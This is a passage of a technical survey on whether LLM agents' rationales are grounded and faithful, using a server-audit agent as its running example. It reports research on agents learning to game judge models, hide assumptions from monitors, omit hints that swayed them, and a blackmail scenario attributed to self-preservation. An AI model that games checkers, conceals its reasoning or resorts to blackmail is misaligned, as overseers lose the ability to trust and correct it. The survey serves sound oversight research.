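The guarantee limits how often the planner acts when its choice would be hallucinated, but not the share of its executed actions that are hallucinated. Suppose 200 of 1,000 choices would be hallucinated. The planner carries out at most 10 of these on average. If it also abstains from 90% of the 800 good choices, it carries out 80 of them, so up to 10 of its 90 actions, or 11%, are hallucinated.

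Retries weaken the guarantee further, because each time the planner abstains and proposes new candidates, a hallucinated action gets another chance to pass. Over three independent rounds with a 5% chance each, the probability that at least one passes is about 14%. Feedback should improve later candidates, but it also makes them different from the calibration sets, a difference the proof does not allow for.

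A second result concerns how quickly feedback leads to good actions. It assumes that the model chooses each action with exactly the probability that it is the best one given the feedback so far, and that the feedback is an unbiased numerical score. A language model that reads written explanations may be far from meeting these assumptions, so the result is a reason to expect improvement but doesn't guarantee it.

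#### Results

The experiments used a fine-tuned model with 14 billion parameters and logs from 25 incidents in four public datasets. The planner needed 12.02 actions on average to recover from an incident. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of three much larger models without the planner, needed 16.21, about a third more. "Recovery time" in this work means the number of actions.

The average number of actions rose from 12 to 21 without lookahead and feedback, and the rate of hallucinated actions rose from 2% to 6% without abstention. So abstention seems to have removed about two thirds of hallucinated actions, which is useful but much less than the 95% a reader might expect from the guarantee. Retries may account for some of the difference.

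The planner asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and 1.13 of these requests were unnecessary. The unnecessary requests add little work if a digital twin handles them, but more if an expert has to.

### When simulated outcomes can filter out bad actions

An earlier method by the same team, which Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025) describe in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, always chooses the candidate with the shortest simulated recovery and never abstains. Its definition of a hallucinated action is slightly narrower, covering only actions that leave the expected recovery time unchanged. Shutting down an unrelated server, which lengthens recovery, would count only under the later definition.

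The slides that Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu presented under the same title in 2026 give a condition under which this choice is safe. If at least one candidate is not hallucinated, the planner will choose one that is not hallucinated as long as

δ > 2η‖J‖∞(‖J̃‖∞ + 1)

- δ is the smallest reduction in expected recovery time that any useful action brings.
- η is an upper limit on how far the model's predictions of what happens next differ from reality, added up over all possible next states. It lies between 0 and 2.
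- J is the true expected time to recovery from a given state, and J̃ is the model's estimate of it. The signs around them mean the largest value over all states.

The difference between useful and useless actions must be too large for the model's prediction errors to hide. These errors matter more in long recoveries because they accumulate over every simulated step. The full paper adds that the planner must run enough simulations for their average to be accurate.

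If a useful action saves at least one step and both maximum times are 13 steps, the condition requires η to be below 1/364, or about 0.003. No language model is likely to predict a network's behaviour that accurately. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, so the method can work without meeting it. In the team's tests, recovery took an average of 13.46 actions with the planning step and 20.87 without it.

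At least one candidate must also be useful. If each candidate is hallucinated with probability h, all N are hallucinated with probability hᴺ, which is 6.4% for h = 0.4 and N = 3. This formula applies to a single situation, and extra candidates help least in situations where h is highest. If h is 0.8 in half of all incidents and 0 in the rest, the average is still 0.4, but all three candidates will be hallucinated in 25.6% of incidents.

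### Replanning when the alerts are unexpected

Both of these planners test an action against the model's own predictions. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026 AAAI symposium) adds a comparison with what the network reports, so its agent closely resembles the correction loop.

The agent first makes an assumption about the attacker's tactics. It uses this assumption to simulate three candidate actions, chooses the one with the shortest recovery, and predicts the type and priority of the alerts that should follow. If the actual alerts differ significantly from the predicted ones, the assumption is probably wrong. GPT-5.2 then compares the two sets of alerts and suggests other tactics from a fixed list, and the agent makes a new plan.

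The researchers fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 50,000 examples from an incident-response dataset. On 17,600 other examples, it predicted the recovery state exactly 98% of the time, but it was worse at predicting alerts. Its F1 score, which combines the share of predicted alerts that were right with the share of actual alerts it predicted, was between 0.74 and 0.88 for the four most common combinations of attack tactics, but only 0.57 for normal activity. When activity is normal, a mismatch between predicted and actual alerts is therefore weak evidence against the agent's assumption.

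For the main test, the researchers used the same four incident datasets as the planners above. The baselines were Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek-R1 and the earlier method by Hammar's team.

| System | Average recovery time |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' agent | 10.3 |
| The same agent without adaptation to alerts | 12.62 |
| Earlier method by Hammar's team | 13.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.21 |
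| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.09 |
| o3 | 17.28 |

The abstract reports recovery up to 23% faster than with frontier models. That figure matches the comparison with the earlier method, since 10.3 is about 23% less than 13.46. The reduction compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro would be 36%.

Neither percentage is safe to rely on. All the baseline averages are identical to those on the earlier slides, which suggests that Gao and colleagues copied them instead of rerunning the baselines. In their own scoring, they count one unit of time for each action, add one more for each superfluous action, and set the time to 20 if recovery fails. GPT-5.2 helps to correct the agent and also helps to grade it, by deciding which actions are superfluous.

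The comparison with and without adaptation is more informative because the researchers built both versions. Reacting to unexpected alerts shortened recovery by about 18%. However, the incidents were recordings, so the alerts could not reflect how a live network would have responded to the agent's actions. The incidents also typically involved only about five recovery actions. Adaptation might help more in longer incidents, as Gao and colleagues expect, but the agent already took 20 minutes to plan five actions.

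### Training agents to use their evidence

The marks in a prompt disappear when the run ends, and the model starts the next run with the same habits. Reinforcement learning can change these habits. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt with a *reward*, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

The simplest reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. As *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) points out, this gives an undeserved high reward to incorrect reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. In the audit, the reward could favour guessing. Suppose 90% of the servers in the training networks are outdated and each version query deducts 0.15 points for the time it takes. An agent that always writes "outdated" averages 0.9 points per server, while one that checks first averages 0.85. Training would teach the agent to stop checking,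 and this would become apparent only on a network with fewer outdated servers.

Several recent methods therefore also reward the steps that lead to the answer. They differ in what they count as grounding.

| Method | What earns the reward |
|---|---|
| *EG-GRPO* | Finding a piece of required evidence for the first time, as identified by a judge model |
| *Clearing the FoG* | Retrieving facts from a database that are known to support the answer |
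| *Making Every Tool Call Count* | Looking for the necessary evidence before a tool call and extracting it from the result afterwards |
| *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* | Reasoning sentences that follow from the evidence, according to a language model |

The rewards in *EG-GRPO* (2026) and *Clearing the FoG* (2026) encourage an agent to run the version query, but an agent can retrieve the right line and still misreport it. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) addresses this by checking what the agent takes from the query result. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) comes closest to the support labels used for rationales, because it checks each sentence of the reasoning and adds the outcome of those checks to the reward for a correct answer.

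A reward for using tools can give a model credit even when the tool call fails. *ARCHER* (2026) trains small models to use a calculator. When a problem requires one, the model gets 0.2 points for calling it, 0.2 for receiving an observation and 0.6 for staying consistent with the correct calculation. An error message counts as an observation, so a model whose only call fails can still get 0.4 points. In the audit, a similar reward would give the agent credit for a version query that timed out.

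#### Rewarding the use of evidence

*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang et al., 2025) describes agents that learned to call search tools without using the results. The paper calls this "tool-call hacking" and attributes it to rewards based only on the format and the final answer. It proposes a three-part remedy.

Every search result gets an identifier. After each search, the agent must state whether the results were helpful and, if so, cite the identifiers it used. It gains a point if the format is correct and the identifiers exist, and loses one otherwise.

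Second, the training program changes the evidence. If the agent called its results helpful, the program replaces the cited passages with unrelated text and measures the probability q that the agent would still call them helpful. The agent gains more reward the further q falls. If the agent called the results unhelpful, the program inserts a relevant-looking passage and rewards the agent for a rise in q.

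Third, a judge model scores whether the cited evidence supports the final answer. Early in training, this score counts for more than the correctness of the answer, but the weight shifts toward correctness as the agent improves.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way and compared it with an agent that had the same tools but only format and answer rewards. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, a judge model accepted 67.2% and 78.0% of the first model's answers, compared with 61.7% and 67.4% of the other agent's. The gain also appeared in a score based on word overlap with the correct answer, so the judge's preferences alone do not explain it. Without the reward for supported answers, training became unstable and often collapsed.

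These figures measure the answers, not the number of unsupported claims in the reasoning. The reward also has two gaps that would matter in an audit. First, the agent earns the citation point if the cited passage exists, even if it doesn't establish the claim. Second, a language model writes the inserted passages, which need not be true, so the agent earns a reward for being swayed by text that only looks relevant. An audit version of this insertion test should use a line that establishes the claim.

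#### Learning to satisfy the checker

Rewarding an agent for a checker's approval can teach it to hide hallucinated assumptions from the checker. Suppose a judge model misses one hallucinated assumption in five. That rate is fixed in ordinary use, but it can rise during training because the agent is rewarded whenever it words an assumption in a way the judge overlooks. The agent might replace "the server is outdated" with "the scan is consistent with an outdated server" and schedule the same upgrade. It might also leave the assumption out of the rationale, since the judge can't mark an unstated claim as unsupported.

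The judge's figures would then improve while the agent kept guessing. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring a model's reasoning can teach it to obscure that reasoning or to game the monitor. Their method also uses a judge, but only as one part of the reward.

An operator can reduce this risk by basing as much of the reward as possible on facts that wording cannot change, such as whether a version query came before the upgrade and returned a version. The training tasks should include well-maintained and neglected networks in similar numbers, so that no single guess is right most of the time.

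Progress should be measured separately from the training judge's approval. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) labels each reasoning step as grounded or not and breaks the average down by how strong the available evidence was. This breakdown would show whether an agent's reasoning has become better supported or the agent has just received easier tasks. The person or judge assigning these labels should have had no part in the training. If the training judge's approval rises and the independent labels do not improve, the agent has probably learned which errors the judge misses.

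## Whether a supported rationale is the real reason for the action

An agent that has learned to leave assumptions out of its rationale can satisfy a judge model while still acting on those assumptions. Every claim in the rationale may be supported, yet the rationale may give the wrong reason for the action. Support is therefore different from *faithfulness*. A rationale is faithful if the reason it states is the one that led the model to the action.

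### Four combinations

Suppose the SSH package on an Ubuntu host is version 8.9p1-3ubuntu0.15, and Ubuntu's notice lists 8.9p1-3ubuntu0.16 as the fixed version. The agent writes that the server is outdated and schedules an upgrade.

| | The stated reason led to the upgrade | The stated reason did not lead to the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The agent has read both versions and upgrades because the installed one is lower | The agent cites both versions correctly, but it upgrades every SSH server it finds |
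| Unsupported | The agent has only the port scan, guesses that the server is outdated and upgrades because of the guess | The agent has only the port scan and writes "outdated", but it would have upgraded without that belief |

Faithfulness, unlike support, depends on what the agent would have done under different conditions, which the record of a single run does not show.

An agent that upgrades every server regardless of version, but cites the correct versions in its rationales, will pass a check of whether its claims are true. An administrator who reads a rationale will conclude that the agent compares versions, and may discover the mistake only when the agent interrupts a service that was already patched.

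How to fix an unsupported claim depends on whether the claim caused the action. If an agent upgraded because it guessed the version, a version query can prevent the upgrade. If it would have upgraded anyway, perhaps because all the earlier steps in its record ended in upgrades, the query will correct the claim but not the action.

### Testing the stated reason by intervention

To find out whether a cited observation mattered, the operator can change it and rerun the step.

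1. Save a copy of everything the agent had received when it wrote the rationale.
2. In the copy, replace the installed version with the repaired one wherever it appears, including in the agent's notes and summaries.
3. Let the agent write a new rationale and propose an action, without carrying the action out.
4. Repeat step 3 many times with the changed copy and equally often with the original.

| New rationale | New action | Likely explanation |
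|---|---|---|
| Cites the repaired version | Records the host as patched | The version influenced both |
| Cites the repaired version | Upgrades anyway | The version did not decide the action |
| Still gives the old version | Records the host as patched | The version influenced the action, but the rationale does not reflect this |
| Still gives the old version | Upgrades anyway | The agent ignored the observation, and its claim is now contradicted |

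The operator can also remove the version instead of replacing it. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) found that tool-using agents may continue to act when decisive evidence is missing, and that they responded more to a conflicting claim from the requester than to missing evidence alone. Replacing the version usually gives a clearer result because it predicts a particular action, whereas an agent with no version may run the query again.

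The rationale and the action may both change when an observation changes, even if the action does not depend on the rationale. The model could have used the observation separately to write the rationale and to choose the action. To test whether the action depends on the rationale, the operator changes the rationale and leaves the observations alone. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) sets this standard for models that drive vehicles. If someone replaces "lane keeping" with "turn right" in the model's reasoning, the planned path must turn right, even though the camera images still suggest staying in the lane.

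The same test works for an unsupported claim. The operator replaces "the server is outdated" with "the installed version is unknown", deletes the sentence announcing the upgrade, and lets the agent choose an action. If the agent schedules the upgrade as often as before, the claim probably didn't influence the decision. If it runs a version query instead, the upgrade depended on the claim.

#### Why one rerun is not enough

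Suppose an agent upgrades 80% of the time regardless of the version. If it is rerun once with the original version and once with the changed version, the two actions will differ 32% of the time, even though the version has no effect.

Let a be the share of upgrades in n reruns with the original input, and b the share in n reruns with the changed input. The effect of the change is a − b, with an approximate 95% margin of

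1.96 √(a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/n)

If the agent upgrades in 18 of 20 original reruns and 12 of 20 changed ones, the estimated effect is 30 percentage points, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 55. With the same rates in 100 reruns of each, the range narrows to between 19 and 41. If the agent upgrades in 90 of 100 reruns of each, the claim could still shift the rate by as much as about 8 points.

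Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, generated 100 continuations for each sentence of reasoning they tested. They found that a model often brings back a deleted idea later in the text. For example, an agent might leave "outdated" out of its first sentence but write it in its third, so the deletion wouldn't test whether the idea affected the action. They therefore resampled until the idea stayed out of the whole text, and measured its effect from those runs.

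The main example was a published scenario in which models resort to blackmail, apparently to protect themselves. Sentences about self-preservation were easy to remove and had almost no effect on the decision, so the motive the models stated explained very little of what they did. Sentences that formed a plan had more effect.

The wording of an edit matters too. When Macar and colleagues inserted sentences meant to discourage the blackmail, handwritten ones changed the outcome little, while sentences with similar meaning that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects. So if the agent still makes the upgrade after a handwritten correction, that is weak evidence that the original claim didn't influence the decision. It is better to resample the agent's sentence until one leaves the version open, and continue from there.

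#### What the test cannot settle

An action may have two reasons, each sufficient on its own. If the server is outdated and the administrator has also asked for an upgrade, the agent will still upgrade it when either reason is removed, so the test will wrongly make both look irrelevant. The operator has to remove each reason separately and then both together.

The agent may also notice the edit and correct it. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) inverted the first reasoning step of a GPT-4o agent and let it continue. The answer stayed essentially the same in 92% of general-knowledge cases, 96% of science cases and 20% of mathematics cases. Khanzadeh calls such reasoning "theater", but also observes that the agent often recognised the contradiction in a later step. An agent that corrects an error in writing is using its reasoning, so these percentages overstate how often the written reasoning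 has no effect on the answer. They are also imprecise, since the paper describes 500 queries but reports an audit of only 30 reasoning records.

Editing text can also overstate how much a model relies on its stated reasoning, because the model may follow an inserted sentence even if it had not relied on the original one. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compared text editing with *activation patching*, which changes the model's internal numerical state at the words where it gives an intermediate result. The tasks were artificial look-ups of two to six steps, and each change had a known expected answer. With the small model Qwen3-4B, editing the text produced that answer in 88.2% of cases and patching in 76.9%.

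Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates faithfulness. They may be right, but some of the gap between editing and patching could come from failed patches, because patching the original fact in the prompt, their upper limit, worked only 83% of the time. Patching also requires access to the model's internals, which the operator of a commercial model does not have.

### Whether models mention what influenced them

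Researchers can also plant an influence and check whether the model mentions it, instead of editing a reason the model gave. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this approach to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models changed their answers in response to the cues but did not mention the cues in their written reasoning.

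In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to *reasoning models*, which developers train to write long reasoning before they answer. They added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions. As Young reports, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Training that rewarded correct outcomes improved these rates only modestly. Models that learned during training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

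Young repeated the experiment with 12 openly available reasoning models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer. One hint only reordered the options. The other five were written and changed 10,276 answers.

Young measured acknowledgement in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, certain keywords counted as acknowledgement, and three other models judged the remaining cases.

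| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, Sonnet (%) | Acknowledged, keywords first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| An expert's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| An answer key obtained without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |
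| All | 10,276 | 69.7 | 82.6 |

By Sonnet's labels, the models ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). The choice of measure matters a great deal, because models almost always mentioned the expert, but Sonnet judged that their reasoning relied on the expert only about half the time. A model that writes "a professor thinks it is B, but I will work it out myself" and then settles on B has mentioned the professor's opinion without admitting that it influenced the answer.

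DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, compared with 39% in the Anthropic study. Young's hints were more explicit, his judge applied a broader criterion, and the model may have changed between the studies. These rates aren't fixed properties of a model and can't be applied to an auditing agent. The low rate for a model's own earlier answer is still concerning, because agents constantly read their own summaries.

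In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young suspects that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves little room for it. Either way, a short rationale written for a supervisor may omit influences that appear in the longer reasoning before it, so operators should log and check both if they can.

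Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for models that give the same yes-or-no answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. An operator could test an agent this way by asking, in separate runs, whether the installed version is lower than the patched one and whether it is at least as high. If the agent answers yes to both, at least one of its justifications is unsound. Reasoning models were more faithful than the others in the paper, but not fully faithful.

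#### Influence without a false sentence

A hint can also influence an answer through many small choices in the reasoning. Macar and colleagues took 40 problems in which a hint had swayed the model's answer but the model had not mentioned it. They copied progressively more of the model's reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint seems to have affected which facts the model recalled and how readily it reconsidered. Across the problems, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt included a hint.

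In the audit, the task text might mention that last year's auditor found the SSH servers outdated. The agent could then cite a low version number and an old configuration file but omit the line showing that the fixes are installed. Every claim would be supported, but the selection of evidence would be biased. A reviewer can catch this only by looking for relevant observations that the rationale leaves out.

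### Explaining another system's mistakes

Some operators have a language model explain the actions of a separate system. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (ICML 2026) tested such explanations for an agent that tracked electricity demand in Germany and raised or lowered generation. The agent used *active inference*, a method in which an agent keeps a probability estimate of the state of its environment and chooses actions that it expects will keep the estimate accurate and bring about preferred outcomes. At each step, a language model received the estimate, the latest reading, the forecast and the action, and wrote one sentence explaining the action to the operator.

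For each language model, the researchers selected 20 steps where the agent had acted wrongly. An action was wrong if it went against the next change in demand and the agent's own planner rated an action in the opposite direction as better. The researchers then counted how often the explanation justified the wrong action.

| Language model | Wrong actions justified | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 of 20 (80%) | 58–92% |
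| Claude 3 Opus | 16 of 20 (80%) | 58–92% |
| Gemini | 19 of 20 (95%) | 76–99% |

The explanations described the wrong actions as saving costs, smoothing demand or following the forecast. The quantities they cited were correct, so a program comparing the numbers with the record would have found no errors. The sample is too small to rank the three models.

Raval and colleagues used a prompt that encouraged the model to agree with the action. They asked it to explain why the agent chose the action, presented the action as deliberate, and told the model to focus on practical implications, "not the math". They acknowledge that the rates are upper bounds under such a prompt, but they did not try a neutral question, such as whether the action fitted the observed state. Their records don't show how they chose the 20 cases, which came from about eight days of data, and they settled the exact definition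 of a wrong action only after the experiment.

Another problem with that definition is that it uses the next change in demand and the planner's internal ratings, neither of which the explaining model received. Some of the actions may have looked reasonable on the available evidence, and a model that justified them could not have known it was making a mistake. Like GPT-4's explanations of the rescue agents, the experiment is only indirect evidence about how agents explain themselves.

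In a second test, the researchers added 600 megawatts to the demand readings for ten steps. None of the 30 explanations flagged the readings as suspicious. The resulting error in the agent's estimate was only about 0.9% of grid capacity. Without a comparison with a simple statistical detector, it is unclear whether the models should have noticed the error.

### When the reasoning is necessary

Written reasoning may still be evidence about an agent's decisions. The argument is that a model sometimes cannot solve a task without writing out the steps, and the action then depends on information in the text.

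*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by inserting an error into one step, removing the later steps and having the model continue from there. The test used only questions the model had first answered correctly. For the small model Gemma-2-9B, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on exam questions and 40.9% on harder reasoning problems. The model's normal accuracy on these sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%.

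The inserted errors differed between the sets, but difficulty mattered even when the type of error was the same. On hard multi-step arithmetic, changed numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases. On the easy tasks, the model mostly ignored the faulty step, so its text was weak evidence of how it reached the answer. Jia and Mu see a dilemma for monitoring, because on hard tasks errors spread before a monitor can intervene. This dilemma need not apply to agents, since a checker can examine the rationale before the action takes place.

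*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, October 2026) reports the experiment closest to the audit. An agent had to archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones. Occasional messages announced that a file's lock had been switched but not whether the file was now locked, so the agent had to work that out from its record. Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file with reasoning turned off, and in 1.4–2.3% with it turned on. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 15.2% and 3.4–4.8%.

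They then replayed 400 saved situations per model with different text in front of the command. The table shows the share of attempts that broke the rule.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B (%) | Qwen3.5-9B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 40.4 |
| A row of dots as long as the reasoning | 46.6 | 39.6 |
| A correct table of all files and locks | 31.7 | 15.6 |
| The model's own reasoning | 5.8 | 4.3 |

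Extra length did not help, so the benefit came from the content. The correct table helped much less than the reasoning, which suggests that the agent also needed to work out what the facts allowed it to do. An auditing agent may similarly need to write out how the two package versions compare, even if it already has both.

Mouseli and Moayedi also swapped reasoning between paired situations that differed only in whether one file was locked. Across 114 pairs, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when given the reasoning written for the locked version, but moved it in 43 when given the reasoning written for the unlocked version, so its action clearly depended on the text. After a lock had been switched, swapping the reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B but had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B.

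When the researchers edited only the sentences about the lock in the reasoning, the decision to move the file changed in just one pair. In the test on "outdated", an agent may likewise keep the upgrade after someone corrects that word, because the rest of the rationale still leads to it. The operator should therefore also replace the whole rationale before concluding that it had no effect on the decision.

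Both models are small and come from one developer. The text was reasoning written before a command, which may differ from a short rationale written for a supervisor. The results show that reasoning can determine an action, but not that it mentions every influence on the action.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a more practical standard, which is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. It reports that models' explanations of their own answers do help. An operator could test this by showing one group of administrators the agent's rationale and another group only its action, then asking both what the agent would do with a patched server. If the group that saw the rationale does not predict better, the rationale reveals little to them about how the agent decides.

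### Checking claims when faithfulness is unknown

Few operators will rerun every step hundreds of times, so they will usually not know whether a rationale is faithful. Checking its claims is still worthwhile because people act on them and may not recognise an invented fact without help. If the audit report lists a patched server as outdated, the administrator may plan needless maintenance, whatever led the agent to write that.

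Later steps can also rely on the claim, particularly if the agent stores it in memory, as *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns. In the file experiment, Mouseli and Moayedi picked 75 situations in which Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then told it the lock had been switched. When the agent acted without reasoning again, it moved the newly locked file in 31 cases with its earlier notes still present and in 10 with them removed. The notes had been true when the agent wrote them, but an invented claim could presumably mislead a later step in the same way.

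A rationale that passes the claim check doesn't justify trusting the agent's decisions on other servers. For actions that could do serious damage, the operator can run the intervention test on a sample of steps. The operator can also have the upgrade tool itself compare the installed and repaired versions, which blocks a needless upgrade whatever the agent's real reason.
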